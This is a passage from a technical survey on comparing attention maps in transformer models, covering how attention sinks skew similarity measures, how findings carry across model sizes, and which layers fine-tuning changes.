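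In a model with strong sinks, the usual measures can vary only slightly. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that if the sink holds at least 80% of the weight in both rows, the rows' cosine similarity exceeds 0.94 and their JS divergence is below 0.14 nats, however the remaining weight is distributed. The average sink weight in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.84. A cosine similarity of 0.95 between two heads of such a model is therefore hardly evidence that they do the same thing.

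The sink can also change which of two heads seems closer to a third. For example, another row, $q$ = (0.70, 0.24, 0.06), has the same four-to-one preference as $p$ but a weaker sink. With the sink included, $p$ has a cosine of 0.969 with $q$ and 0.996 with $r$, so $r$ looks closer. Without it, $p$ and $q$ are identical. Papamichalis and Ruane drew 50,000 sets of three heads from each of ten models, and removing the sink changed which head was closer in 17% to 47% of sets, depending on the model and the measure. The rates for the two Llama models were 44% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if the results with and without the sink were unrelated.

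Papamichalis and Ruane also repeated Clark and colleagues' grouping of BERT's heads by JS divergence, with and without the sink. The two sets of groups agreed barely more than chance would predict. They call the most prominent group, the heads that attend mainly to separators, an artifact of including the sink. But those heads really do attend to separators, so the group is an artifact only if the grouping should reflect how heads treat the other tokens.

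Removing the sink discards information too. Since the first token's value vector is close to zero, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) approximates a head's output for token *i* as

$$o_i\approx(1-s_i)\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}}\tilde a_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $s_i$ is the weight on the sink and $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the renormalised weights on the other tokens. The sink works like a volume control. With the same value vectors, the head with row $q$ produces an output three times as large as the head with row $p$, because 0.30 of its weight goes to other tokens rather than 0.10. After renormalisation the two rows look the same.

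A pruning experiment by Papamichalis and Ruane suggests that neither including nor excluding the sink is always better. They removed the 20% of heads that were most redundant by JS divergence and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15.3 to 2,094 when the comparison included the sink, but only to 70.5 when it didn't. For Pythia-1.4B the order reversed, and perplexity rose from 20.4 to 33.4 with the sink and to 593 without it.

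It is therefore safer to report the weight on the sink and the difference among the other tokens separately. Papamichalis and Ruane propose a distance based on the logarithms of ratios between weights, and its square is exactly the sum of these two parts. The distance between $p$ and $r$ is 1.96 and comes entirely from the other tokens, while the distance between $p$ and $q$ is 1.10 and comes entirely from the sink. A change from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as one from 0.01 to 0.1, so very small weights could in principle dominate the distance. When Papamichalis and Ruane checked this, such weights accounted for at most 4.6% of the squared distance among the other tokens.

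Entropy, a common measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, depends on both how much attention a sink receives and how the head divides the rest. It falls when a strong sink grows stronger, even if the head divides the rest as before. Attention entropy fell during the training of the Pythia models, and Papamichalis and Ruane calculated how much of the fall sharper attention among the other tokens could not explain. The share was 30% in the model with 70 million parameters, 95% in the one with 1 billion and 79% in the one with 1.4 billion.

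### Other choices that decide the result

Averaging heads before comparing them can erase a change. Suppose one head has the row (0.9, 0.1), another has (0.1, 0.9), and fine-tuning swaps the two rows. The mean row is (0.5, 0.5) before and after fine-tuning, so any divergence between the means is zero, although each head has changed by 1.76 nats of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues average the heads first, whereas *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* computes the divergence for each head and then averages.

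The KL or JS divergence between averaged maps can't exceed the average divergence between the individual heads. A large difference between averaged maps is therefore good evidence of change, but a small one doesn't show that the heads stayed the same. Averaging is still useful for comparing models of different sizes, because it doesn't require matching their heads. Zhao and colleagues show that maps averaged over all heads and layers look very similar in four sizes of Qwen2, though this doesn't establish whether the individual heads match.

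Weights near zero can inflate KL. If a row is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) in the reference map and (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001) in the other, KL is 0.28 nats. If the last weight falls to 0.00000001 instead, with the difference again going to the second token, KL rises to 0.74 nats, although the last token contributes practically nothing to the other map's output in either case. JS is about 0.02 nats both times. If the computer rounds the weight to zero, KL becomes infinite, so researchers often replace zeros with a small constant, whose size then affects the result. They should report that constant and try others, as Papamichalis and Ruane did for their own measure with 0.00001, 0.000001 and 0.0000001. A comparison should leave out the cells that a mask sets to zero.

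This sensitivity makes large averages hard to interpret. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports average KL values of about 7 to 10 for Llama-3.2-1B after fine-tuning, compared with 0 to 1 for Llama-2-7B. With natural logarithms, a value of 7 for one row means that the pretrained weights are about 1,100 times the fine-tuned ones, on a weighted geometric average. An average that high could come from a broad change or from a minority of rows with extremely small weights.

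Text length affects the measured difference even when a study averages over rows instead of summing them. In a model with a mask, the first row is the same in every head. That row is a quarter of the map in a text of four tokens but only 1% in a text of 100, so short texts make maps look more alike. Zhao and colleagues match maps only once a text has at least 20 tokens, and they use at most 100 because they consider similarities between longer lists less accurate. Papamichalis and Ruane compared attention to the first 64 tokens only, which covered 48% to 71% of the total weight. Using 32 or 128 tokens instead changed their share of reversed comparisons by at most two percentage points.

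Both models also need to process the same text. If each writes its own answer, the cells of the two maps no longer refer to the same words. The shared text can come from the fine-tuning task or be unrelated to it. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* uses test examples from the tasks, such as translation, while Gao and colleagues use sentences from five English science articles. A model tuned to translate might attend differently when it translates but much as before when it reads an article. Task text is therefore better for detecting a change, and unrelated text is better for finding out how far the change extends beyond the task.

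Even a few words placed before a sentence can change the attention within it. Gao and colleagues measured this by comparing the attention among the sentence's own words with and without a preceding request to translate or paraphrase it. Since any prefix might have an effect, they repeated the comparison with five random English words in place of the request.

Models with different tokenizers produce maps of different sizes for the same sentence, so no cell-by-cell formula applies. The usual solution is the conversion to words that Clark and colleagues used for BERT. For an attending word $u$ with $|u|$ pieces and an attended word $v$, the new weight is

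$$w_{uv}=\frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{i\in u}\sum_{j\in v}a_{ij}$$

The sum over the attended pieces is the attention that the whole word receives, and the average over the attending pieces keeps each row's total at 1. Suppose that a second model splits "books" in "Mary reads old books" into "book" and "s", with these invented rows:

| | Mary | reads | old | book | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **book** | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
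| **s** | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Adding the last two columns gives "books" a weight of 0.05 in the first row and 0.30 in the second. Averaging the rows gives 0.55 for "Mary", 0.20 for "reads", 0.075 for "old" and 0.175 for "books".

The conversion makes the maps the same size but doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer. For example, if a head always gives all its attention to the previous token, "book" attends to "old" and "s" attends to "book", so the converted row for "books" gives 0.5 to "old" and 0.5 to "books" itself. The head scores only 0.5 as a previous-token head on this word, but would score 1 in a model that kept the word whole.

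Zhao and colleagues instead aligned the two token sequences by their longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both in the same order. Maps from Qwen2-72B had an average cosine of 0.568 with their best matches in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.954 for their best matches in Qwen2-7B. The change of tokenizer may not explain the whole drop, because the second model's family and size also changed.

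### What counts as a large difference?

A raw difference score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because almost any further training shifts a model's attention maps somewhat. A KL divergence of 0.3 nats could be a substantial change for one model and ordinary variation for another.

Researchers can compare the divergence between two models' attention maps with the divergence between two nearly identical models. For this baseline, Gao and colleagues used two versions of Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned Llama, that differed slightly in their separators and in how the training loss was calculated. Researchers can also repeat the same training with several seeds and check whether the difference they are studying is larger than the differences between those runs. They can use a control task, which has the same inputs and outputs as the real task but doesn't require the knowledge under study,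 to measure how much the maps change through fine-tuning alone.

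## Do findings from a small model hold in a larger one?

Researchers often study attention in small models, which need less compute, and hope that the results apply to larger ones. Comparisons between sizes suggest that the same kinds of pattern usually appear in both, but in different proportions and layers. It is harder to show that size causes these differences, because a larger model normally also has more layers and heads, and its developers have often trained it on more text.

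### LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters

In 2023, Gao and colleagues compared language models that newer ones have long since replaced. Four were Meta's first-generation LLaMA models, with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters (7B, 13B, 30B and 65B). The others were Alpaca and Vicuna, instruction-tuned versions of the 7B and 13B models. Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 English instructions with answers generated by GPT-3, and Vicuna on 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT.

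Gao and colleagues computed the divergence between sizes only for 7B and 13B. To judge whether it was large, they compared it with the divergence between two nearly identical versions of Vicuna-13B. They found that the divergence between sizes was clearly larger for LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, and concluded that scaling causes a large change in the overall distribution of attention.

The 7B model has 32 layers and the 13B model has 40, so their layers have no obvious one-to-one match. Gao and colleagues therefore split each model into quarters and compared corresponding quarters. Each quarter contains 256 heads in the smaller model (8 layers of 32 heads) and 400 in the larger (10 layers of 40). Opposite changes in individual heads can cancel out in an average over so many. A small shift in position can also look like a change in behaviour if it crosses the boundary between quarters. For example,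 layer 8 of 32, at a relative depth of 0.25, falls in the first quarter, while layer 11 of 40, at 0.275, falls in the second. The method can detect that the attention maps differ, but not which heads differ or whether they have merely moved.

The reference is also easy to exceed, because both Vicunas started from the same pretrained weights and differ only through fine-tuning, while the 7B and 13B models came from separate training runs. Two 7B models trained with different seeds might also have exceeded it, but the study did not include such a pair. The result therefore shows that the two sizes differ by more than two fine-tunings of one model do, but not that size caused the difference.

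Instruction tuning changed the averaged maps much less. Of the four tuned models, only Vicuna-13B diverged from the corresponding LLaMA by more than the reference. The same was true when the sentences followed an instruction.

The tuned models did respond differently to instructions. In every model, including the untuned LLaMA, putting a request to translate or paraphrase before a sentence changed the attention within that sentence by more than the reference, especially in the early layers. In the deeper layers, the effect faded in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. Replacing the request with five random words produced no such contrast in most layers, so the change in the deeper layers seems to depend on the prefix being an instruction.

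### Comparison with human eye movements

The larger LLaMA models enter the study through a comparison with people. While 52 native and 56 non-native speakers of English read the same articles, a camera had recorded how often their eyes moved from each word to each other word. These counts form a square table, much like an attention map. For every layer, Gao and colleagues found the weighted combination of its heads that best predicted a reader's backward eye movements. They divided the share of variation that it explained ($R^2$) by the share that the average of the reader's group explained, and took the best layer as the model's score:

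| Model | Native readers | Non-native readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (0.8B) | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | 53.0% | 62.4% |
| LLaMA-13B | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| LLaMA-30B | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| LLaMA-65B | 64.1% | 70.1% |

These percentages are relative to a low ceiling. The average native reader explained only about 16% of the variation in an individual's eye movements, so a model that scored 64% explained about 10% of it.

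Gao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the native score and the logarithm of model size. The correlation is based on five models, and GPT-2, which extends the size range most, belongs to a different family. For a model with 100 billion parameters, they project 89% for native readers and 99% for non-native readers, but a straight line through their figures gives only about 70% and 77%.

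Part of the rise could come from the number of heads. A layer has 32 heads in LLaMA-7B and 64 in LLaMA-65B, and adding predictors to a regression never worsens its fit to the data it was fitted on. The articles contain very roughly 8,000 usable pairs of words, so 32 extra heads with random attention would raise $R^2$ by about 0.004. That would account for 2 or 3 of the 11 points between the native scores of the smallest and largest LLaMA. Testing the regression on held-out sentences would remove this advantage, but the paper doesn't mention such a test. The amount of training text is another possible cause, since the score rises most between 13B and 30B, where Meta also increased the training data from about 1 trillion tokens to 1.4 trillion.

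Tuning lowered the native scores slightly, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. But the decline was widespread in the 13B models, where 16 of Alpaca's 40 layers resembled native readers significantly less than LLaMA's did, and only four resembled them more.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much of a layer's attention three simple patterns could explain: attending to the first word, to the previous word and to the word itself. From 7B to 13B, this share fell substantially in the deeper half of the layers in all three model families and rose a little in the second quarter. The trend continued in LLaMA-30B. Instruction tuning had a smaller, opposite effect. Such patterns may therefore account for less of the attention in a larger model, even if a previous-word head found in a small model has a counterpart there.

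### Matching single heads in Qwen2

The 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. Heads in Qwen2-72B had an average cosine similarity of 0.954 with their best matches in Qwen2-7B, but only 0.568 with those in Llama-3.2-1B. Within a family, almost every head of the large model appears to have a close counterpart in a model a tenth of its size.

That figure needs some caution because the maps included the first token, and a strong shared sink can produce a cosine that high by itself. Zhao and colleagues do not report how strong Qwen2's sinks are. The sink may also explain part of the drop between families. Llama 3 starts each text with a special token that usually serves as its sink. Qwen2 does not add one, so Zhao and colleagues would have discarded Llama's when they aligned the tokens the two models shared.

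Many heads in the large model can also share the same best match in the small one. When the maps came from Qwen2-0.5B, one map was the usual best match for more than 1,200 of the large model's 5,120 heads, while the first 40 maps were hardly ever the best match for any head. A finding about one of those early heads might therefore have no counterpart in the large model, despite the high average.

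When Zhao and colleagues put a smaller model's attention maps into the second half of the large model, maps from Qwen2-7B raised log perplexity less than maps from Qwen2-0.5B. Log perplexity was 2.136 in the intact model, 2.414 with the 7B maps and 2.577 with the 0.5B maps. The researchers suspect that the 7B model did better because it had more maps to choose from.

How well the replacement worked depended heavily on the layer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, Qwen2-72B scored 82% to 83% with replaced maps in either of its last two blocks of eight layers, but only 54% to 57% with replaced maps in either of the first two. Yet the first half of the model, apart from its first two layers, had the closest matches. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small errors in early layers accumulate through later ones. A cosine close to 1 therefore doesn't guarantee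 that one head can replace another.

When they repeated the replacement with Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-70B, only the last layers tolerated it, whereas Qwen2 had also tolerated it in layers 16 to 40. So even within this study, a result about where large and small models agree did not fully hold across model families.

### How both results can be true

Two models can contain the same kinds of head in different proportions. Suppose every head in both models has either the attention row (0.9, 0.1) or the row (0.1, 0.9). In the small model 80% of the heads have the first row, and in the large model 40% do. Every head in the large model then has an identical counterpart in the small one, so the average best-match cosine is 1. But the averaged row is (0.74, 0.26) in the small model and (0.42, 0.58) in the large one. The symmetrised KL divergence between these rows is 0.22 nats, and the token with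 the most attention is the first in the small model but the second in the large one.

Zhao and colleagues measured something like the first quantity, and Gao and colleagues measured something like the second. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zhao and colleagues also found that the averaged maps of four Qwen2 sizes look very similar. They judged that by eye, on maps that included the sink. Gao and colleagues dropped the special token at the start of the text, rescaled the remaining weights and compared the result with a demanding reference. Two averaged maps that share a strong stripe in the first column can look alike and still differ a good deal elsewhere. The two studies also used different models, and their results don't show how much that matters. Computing both measures on the same pair of models, with and without the sink, would settle it.

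### Patterns that recur across sizes

Attention to the first token is the best-documented pattern of this kind. Kaul and colleagues found it in the four public GPT-2 models, from Small (137 million parameters) to XL (1.6 billion), and in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most of these models, the pattern is well established after the first layer or two. Its strength varies more, with the first token receiving the largest weight in 76% of all rows in GPT-2 Medium and 98% in the Llama models.

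Kaul and colleagues also trained their own models, which makes it easier to see what else varied:

| Model | Training tokens | Rows in which the first token gets the largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 60M | 21 billion | 49% |
| GPT-2 design, 130M | 42 billion | 53% |
| GPT-2 design, 350M | 126 billion | 58% |
| GPT-2 design, 1.4B | 79 billion | 65% |
| Llama 2 design, 130M | 42 billion | 11% |

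Across the first three rows, size and training data grow together, so either could explain the rise. The fourth model saw fewer tokens than the third and still had a higher share, which favours size, although this is a single pair of runs. Training length matters too, since a 130M model of nearly the same design had a share of only about 31% after 5 billion tokens. The two 130M designs in the table differ by 42 percentage points, far more than the smallest and largest GPT-2 do. First-token attention dominates the public Llama models, which are much larger and had far more training, but someone who had studied only the small Llama would have thought it a minor feature of that design.

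A second recurring pattern appears in the deeper layers, where attention maps often have a rank close to 1. A map has rank 1 if all its rows are multiples of one another. Since each row sums to 1, the rows are then identical, so the head attends to the same tokens whichever token is attending. Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Collapses*, measured the approximate rank of attention maps in GPT-2 models with 24, 36 and 48 layers. They decomposed each map into components and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the sum of the squared weights. In many deeper layers of all three models, the count was close to one for every head. They report the same tendency in newer models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.

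Sanyal and colleagues interpret this as nearly uniform averaging over the text, but a strong sink would produce the same result. If a head gives 80% of every row to the first token and 20% to whichever token is relevant, the first column contains at least 94% (0.64/0.68) of the total squared weight. The head then counts as rank 1 even though a fifth of its attention depends on the text.

They have separate evidence that these layers contribute little. They took a trained 12-layer GPT-2 and used four of its layers at a time to initialize a new four-layer model. Starting from layers 1 to 4 or 5 to 8 helped the new model learn, but starting from layers 9 to 12 was hardly better than starting from random weights. If larger models have more layers like these, a head near the top of a small model may have no useful counterpart at the same relative depth in a large one.

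BERT comes in a range of sizes, which allows a similar check for models without a mask. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) examined eleven such models in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*: six sizes of BERT from tiny to large, three more BERT-base models with different seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. Each cell in their maps shows the size of the vector that one token contributes to another, rather than the attention weight alone, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector counts for little. Measuring vectors also let them recompute the map after each later step in the layer and see how much that step changed it.

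In the eleven models, the largest changes generally came in the middle to late layers, from the small network that processes each token separately and from the normalisation step, which rescales the vectors. In BERT-base, for example, this per-token network had its largest effects in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. In the study's two left-to-right models, GPT-2 and OPT with about 120 million parameters each, the network instead had large effects in the early layers. The type of model made a more visible difference than its size. Kobayashi and colleagues call the trend across models only "somewhat consistent", and it can mean little for BERT-tiny, which has two layers.

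### Vision models

Findings from a small image transformer can fail to hold in a larger one. These models divide a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token, so an attention map shows which parts of the picture a token attends to. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that a few patches, often of plain background, attract a great deal of attention for no visible reason. In DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta, these artefacts appeared only in the three largest of the six sizes examined. Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input removed the artefacts. Kaul and colleagues regard this as the same phenomenon as the first-token sink in language models. If so, it appears at very different sizes in the two kinds of model, since their smallest language model, with 60 million parameters, already had a strong sink.

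The artefacts matter to people who use the maps. *Prompt-Guided Attention Head Selection for Focus-Oriented Image Retrieval* (Nozawa, Lin and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that heads in the last layer of DINOv2 attend to different objects. A user marks an object in a photograph, and the method adds up each head's attention to the marked patches. It keeps the heads with the highest totals, switches off the rest, and searches for similar pictures using the heads it kept.

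The method chooses heads anew for each picture, so it doesn't need a list of head numbers, which would be useless for a model of another size. It still depends on the larger model also dividing objects among its heads, which has to be checked separately for every size.

### Separating size from what changes with it

Researchers comparing model sizes can hold the training data constant fairly easily if the developer trained every size on the same text. The Pythia models meet this condition, and Trott found that their previous-token heads appeared at similar times in training but in different layers. The LLaMA models do not meet it, because the two larger ones were trained on more text. Neither do the GPT-2 models from Kaul and colleagues, who trained each size on a different amount.

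Depth and the number of heads are harder to hold constant, because developers usually add layers and heads to make a model larger. Some public models differ only in layer width, such as Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which both have 24 layers with 16 heads each. With other pairs, researchers can at least keep the extra heads from affecting the measurement, for example by drawing random subsets of the larger model's heads to match the number in the smaller one, and repeating the draw to see how much the result varies. Claims about proportions, such as the share of heads with a sink, don't have this problem.

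The most important missing comparison is between models of the same size trained from different seeds. If two 7B models from different seeds differed as much as a 7B and a 13B model, we could learn little about scaling from the difference between sizes. Developers rarely train a large model twice, so this check is realistic mainly at small sizes. Researchers can use PolyPythias to run it on models of up to 410 million parameters.

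The evidence becomes thinner as models get larger. Many of the results on particular patterns come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues studied models with up to 65 billion, but only to compare attention with eye movements. Zhao and colleagues tested whether attention maps could be replaced in models with 70 and 72 billion. None of these large models had a second version trained from a different random seed. Outside researchers can't run the comparison on commercial models such as ChatGPT, because the companies don't release the attention weights.

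## What does fine-tuning change in the attention maps?

Each head keeps its place in the model during fine-tuning, so researchers can directly compare its attention maps from before and after. An early study of BERT found that the last layers changed most. Later studies of other models and tasks have found the clearest changes in the early, middle or late layers, and in one case no visible change.

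### BERT on seven language tasks

Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of English language understanding. Most of the tasks involve deciding how two pieces of text relate, such as whether they mean the same thing or whether one implies the other. For each of the model's 144 attention heads, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the flattened attention maps before and after fine-tuning, and averaged it over up to 1,000 examples from the task's validation set.

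On six tasks, the last two layers changed most. The exception was a task that involved deciding whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and the paper doesn't explain why. The amount of training data is unlikely to be the reason, because the Quora set has about 400,000 examples and a task with about 440,000 followed the general pattern.

BERT's attention sinks remained after fine-tuning. On all seven tasks, the earlier layers of the tuned models attended most to the start token and the later layers to the separators. Kovaleva and colleagues had expected stripes on words that matter for the task. After tuning, some heads did attend more to nouns and direct objects on three of the tasks, and to negation words on a fourth, but these weights were negligible compared with those on the special tokens.

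The sinks may also have affected which layers seemed to change. If tuning left the large weights on the separators in place, the cosine similarity in BERT's middle layers would stay high even if the rest of the attention changed considerably. Repeating the comparison without the special tokens would have tested this.

### Do the layers that change hold what the model learned?

The fine-tuned models scored 35.9 points higher on average than the pretrained model. Kovaleva and colleagues inferred that the last two layers encode the task-specific features behind this gain, while the earlier layers hold more general information. They may be right, but a large change in a layer's attention maps doesn't prove it.

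The 35.9-point gain comes from fine-tuning the whole model, including parts that have nothing to do with attention. Pretrained BERT scored 49.1% on a two-way choice between positive and negative sentiment, about the same as guessing. The output layer that turns BERT's vectors into an answer had presumably not been trained yet, so some of the gain must come from training that layer.

A head's attention map can also change when its own query and key matrices have not. Suppose a head in layer 12 computes scores of 1 and 0 for two tokens, which softmax turns into attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If fine-tuning alters an earlier layer in a way that changes the second token's vector and raises its score to 2, the attention weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so the head now attends more to the second token.

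A change in layer 3 can alter the attention maps of every later layer, but not those of earlier layers. So even if fine-tuning adjusted all the layers equally, we should expect larger differences in the maps near the top.

The comparison has a further problem in BERT's last layer. The model's answer depends only on the start token's final vector, so only that token's row in each of the layer's maps can affect the answer. With a 50-token input, the other 49 rows make up 98% of the rows compared. Those rows helped BERT predict hidden words during pretraining, but fine-tuning removes that need, so they can change without helping or harming the task. Kovaleva and colleagues also looked at the start token's row alone and found the largest weights on the separators for four tasks and on punctuation for the other three.

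Comparing the weights as well as the maps helps to locate a change. The tool Younes used for his Arabic and English models charts how similar each head's maps are before and after tuning, and does the same in a separate chart for its query, key and value matrices. If a head's map has changed but its weights hardly have, the cause is probably in an earlier layer.

The reverse case is harder to interpret, because different weights can produce identical maps. If tuning doubled a head's query matrix and halved its key matrix, the dot products and the map would stay the same. But for three matrices of equal size, joined into one list as in Younes's tool, the cosine similarity would fall to 0.88. The value matrix doesn't affect the head's own map. A more direct check would be to feed the tuned head the pretrained model's token vectors, so that any remaining difference in the map must come from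 the head itself.

### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared BERT's token vectors, not its attention maps, in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* They fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and dependency parsing (linking each word to the word that governs it).

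To compare two models, they took 5,000 tokens and computed the cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair (about 12.5 million pairs) in each model. They then correlated the two lists of similarities. A high correlation means that tuning left the vectors in much the same arrangement, even if their individual values changed. They also repeated BERT's pretraining three times and averaged the results, so the findings depend less on a single run.

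Fine-tuning on the first two tasks mainly changed the top layers. Fine-tuning on parsing changed the vectors from about layer 5 onwards, which is most of the model. All three tasks used the same pretrained models, so the depth of the change depends on what the model has to learn.

Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the vectors a great deal on text like the task's and much less on other text. Attention maps may well behave the same way, since heads compute them from these vectors, but the study did not measure that. Kovaleva and colleagues used only text from each task, so their similarities probably show more change than they would have on ordinary text.

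The vectors still encoded linguistic information after fine-tuning had changed them substantially. Merchant and colleagues trained small classifiers to recover eight kinds of linguistic label, such as parts of speech, from the vectors. Fine-tuning changed the classifiers' scores by less than 3 points in every case but one. The exception was a gain of 4.35 points in recognising phrases after the model was fine-tuned on parsing.

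*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presented a visual tool that traces attention back through BERT's layers from the start token in the last layer, before and after fine-tuning. In one example, the word "what" in a question attended to the proposed answer in the fine-tuned model but not in the pretrained one.

### Changes in the middle of a ranking model

RankLLaMA-7B is a search model made by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, using low-rank adapters in all 32 layers, to score how relevant a text is to a query. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* compares the two models' attention on 1,000 queries, each paired with a relevant text. The query comes before the text in the input, so the text's tokens can attend to the query's tokens but not vice versa.

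The first token is the sink in this model, and the researchers excluded it. For a set $P_f$ of token pairs, such as all pairs in which a token of the text attends to a token of the query, they calculated each head's share of the remaining attention:

$$N_f=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in P_f,\;j\neq\text{sink}}a_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}}a_{ij}}$$

Suppose "Mary reads" is the query and "old books" is the text in the invented map from the first section. The map's weights outside the sink column add up to 0.96. The weights from the text to "reads" add up to 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33, so their share of that total is 0.33/0.96, or 0.34.

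Attention from the text to the query grew in layers 8 to 22. Attention to rare words grew in layers 8 to 19 but fell in layers 20 to 32. BERT had changed most in its last two layers, the final sixth of the model, which would correspond to about layers 27 to 32 here. The growth in attention to the query ended well before those layers.

Because the measure is a share of the non-sink attention, it can rise while the query's attention weight falls. For example, if a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the sink and 0.10 to the query before tuning, the query's share is 0.20. If tuning changes those weights to 0.80 and 0.06, the share rises to 0.30. This is another reason to report the sink's weight separately.

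The middle layers also seem to matter for ranking. When all the feed-forward networks had adapters, adding adapters to attention in layers 10 to 18 alone recovered more than half of the gain from adding them to attention in every layer. In a second RankLLaMA, tuned to rank whole documents rather than passages, the corresponding region was about layers 7 to 16. Attention from document tokens to the query again changed most clearly around that region, while the other patterns changed less consistently. Each result comes from one published set of weights, so the exact boundaries could shift with another training seed.

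In GPT-2, the clearest changes have appeared in even lower layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (2025) reports that tuning the model to summarise produced the largest KL divergence in layer 2, followed by layer 3. When the model was tuned with low-rank adapters, the divergence from the pretrained model was marked in layers 3 and 5. However, the value in layer 2 was only 0.024, and without a reference divergence it is hard to say whether so small a difference exceeds ordinary variation.

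### Brain recordings

Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied models of electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. The tokens are short stretches of signal. The researchers calculated how much attention each electrode receives in each block, as they call a layer, and drew the result as a map of the head. They compared two models before and after tuning on four tasks and noted the block at which the drawings begin to differ:

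| Task | REVE (22 blocks) | NeuroRVQ (12 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the response to a visual target | 4 | About 5 |
| Classifying imagined movements | 6 | About 5 |
| Classifying actual movements | 16 | About 5 |
| Telling open from closed eyes | No clear point | About 8 |

The REVE results alone cover nearly the whole range, from a change in the first fifth of the model to no visible change. For the movement task, consistent differences began at block 16, though some earlier blocks also had small differences.

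The researchers judged these points by eye. They also averaged the attention over heads, time and participants, so opposite changes in two heads could have cancelled out. The change therefore began at or before the block listed in the table. The table lists no block for open and closed eyes, but individual heads could still have changed.

That last result fits the models' performance. With REVE's pretrained weights frozen and only a new output layer trained, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) was 79.0% on telling open eyes from closed eyes. Tuning the whole model raised it only to 79.9%, so there was little to gain from changing the attention. But the size of the gain doesn't predict where the change starts. Tuning helped REVE most with actual movements, raising accuracy from 54.4% to 69.4%, yet the attention diverged latest on that task.

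Širca and colleagues also tested directly whether the changes in late blocks hold what an EEG model has learned. They cut off each model after a certain number of blocks, attached an output layer and tuned what was left. REVE came close to its full performance with its first 14 blocks, although its attention on actual movements had changed consistently only from block 16 onwards. The shortened model could learn the task without the blocks that had changed most visibly in the full one. Tuning may have taught the remaining blocks to do what the removed ones did, though, so the removed blocks may still have mattered in the full model.

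### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

For chat models, researchers usually ask whether fine-tuning has moved attention towards a particular part of the prompt. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) describes supervised tuning that trained Mistral 7B to follow preferences a user had stated earlier in a conversation. After tuning, a larger share of the attention from answer tokens went to the stated preference. Attention to the rest of the context showed no consistent change, so the corresponding loss was probably spread thinly or came from different places in different conversations.

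General instruction tuning can have a less uniform effect. Gao and colleagues found little change in LLaMA's averaged maps, but a measure aimed at one pattern can detect more change. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) examined repetition priming, in which a word becomes easier to process after its first occurrence. For each repeated word, the study divided the attention to its earlier occurrences by the amount they would receive if attention were spread evenly.

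This ratio was consistently high in pretrained models, but in instruction-tuned models it varied more and declined with model size. Pretrained models that attended more to the earlier occurrences also had a stronger priming effect, but this correlation was weak in the tuned models. A head might therefore still find earlier occurrences of a word after instruction tuning, while its attention predicts the model's behavior less well.

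The layer where two models diverge can depend on how the difference is measured. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) compares two tuned versions of Granite-4.1-3B, a small IBM model. One is the standard instruction-tuned version, and the other was trained with a method called LLMON. The prompts contained a target instruction, the data it applied to, and other instructions meant as distractions.

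On a measure of how strongly attention focuses on the target instruction, the LLMON and standard versions were indistinguishable up to layer 20 and differed clearly from layer 22 onward. But the share of attention that leaked to the distractors already differed from layer 7, where it settled at 5% to 25% in the LLMON version and 20% to 50% in the standard one. Whether the change appears to start in the late layers or near the bottom of the model therefore depends on which measure is used. At layer 31, the standard version gave 47.5% of the attention under study to a single distractor and 14.5% to the target instruction, while the LLMON version gave the target instruction 23.4%.

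In published comparisons, training on human preferences or rewards has changed attention in the late layers. *OI-Bench* (2026) added a fifth option containing a misleading directive to multiple-choice questions, then compared a model before and after training with DPO (preference tuning) and with PPO (reinforcement learning). Both methods reduced the extra attention that heads in the deep layers gave the added option. Attention to the options in general also shifted, so the effect was not specific to the misleading one.

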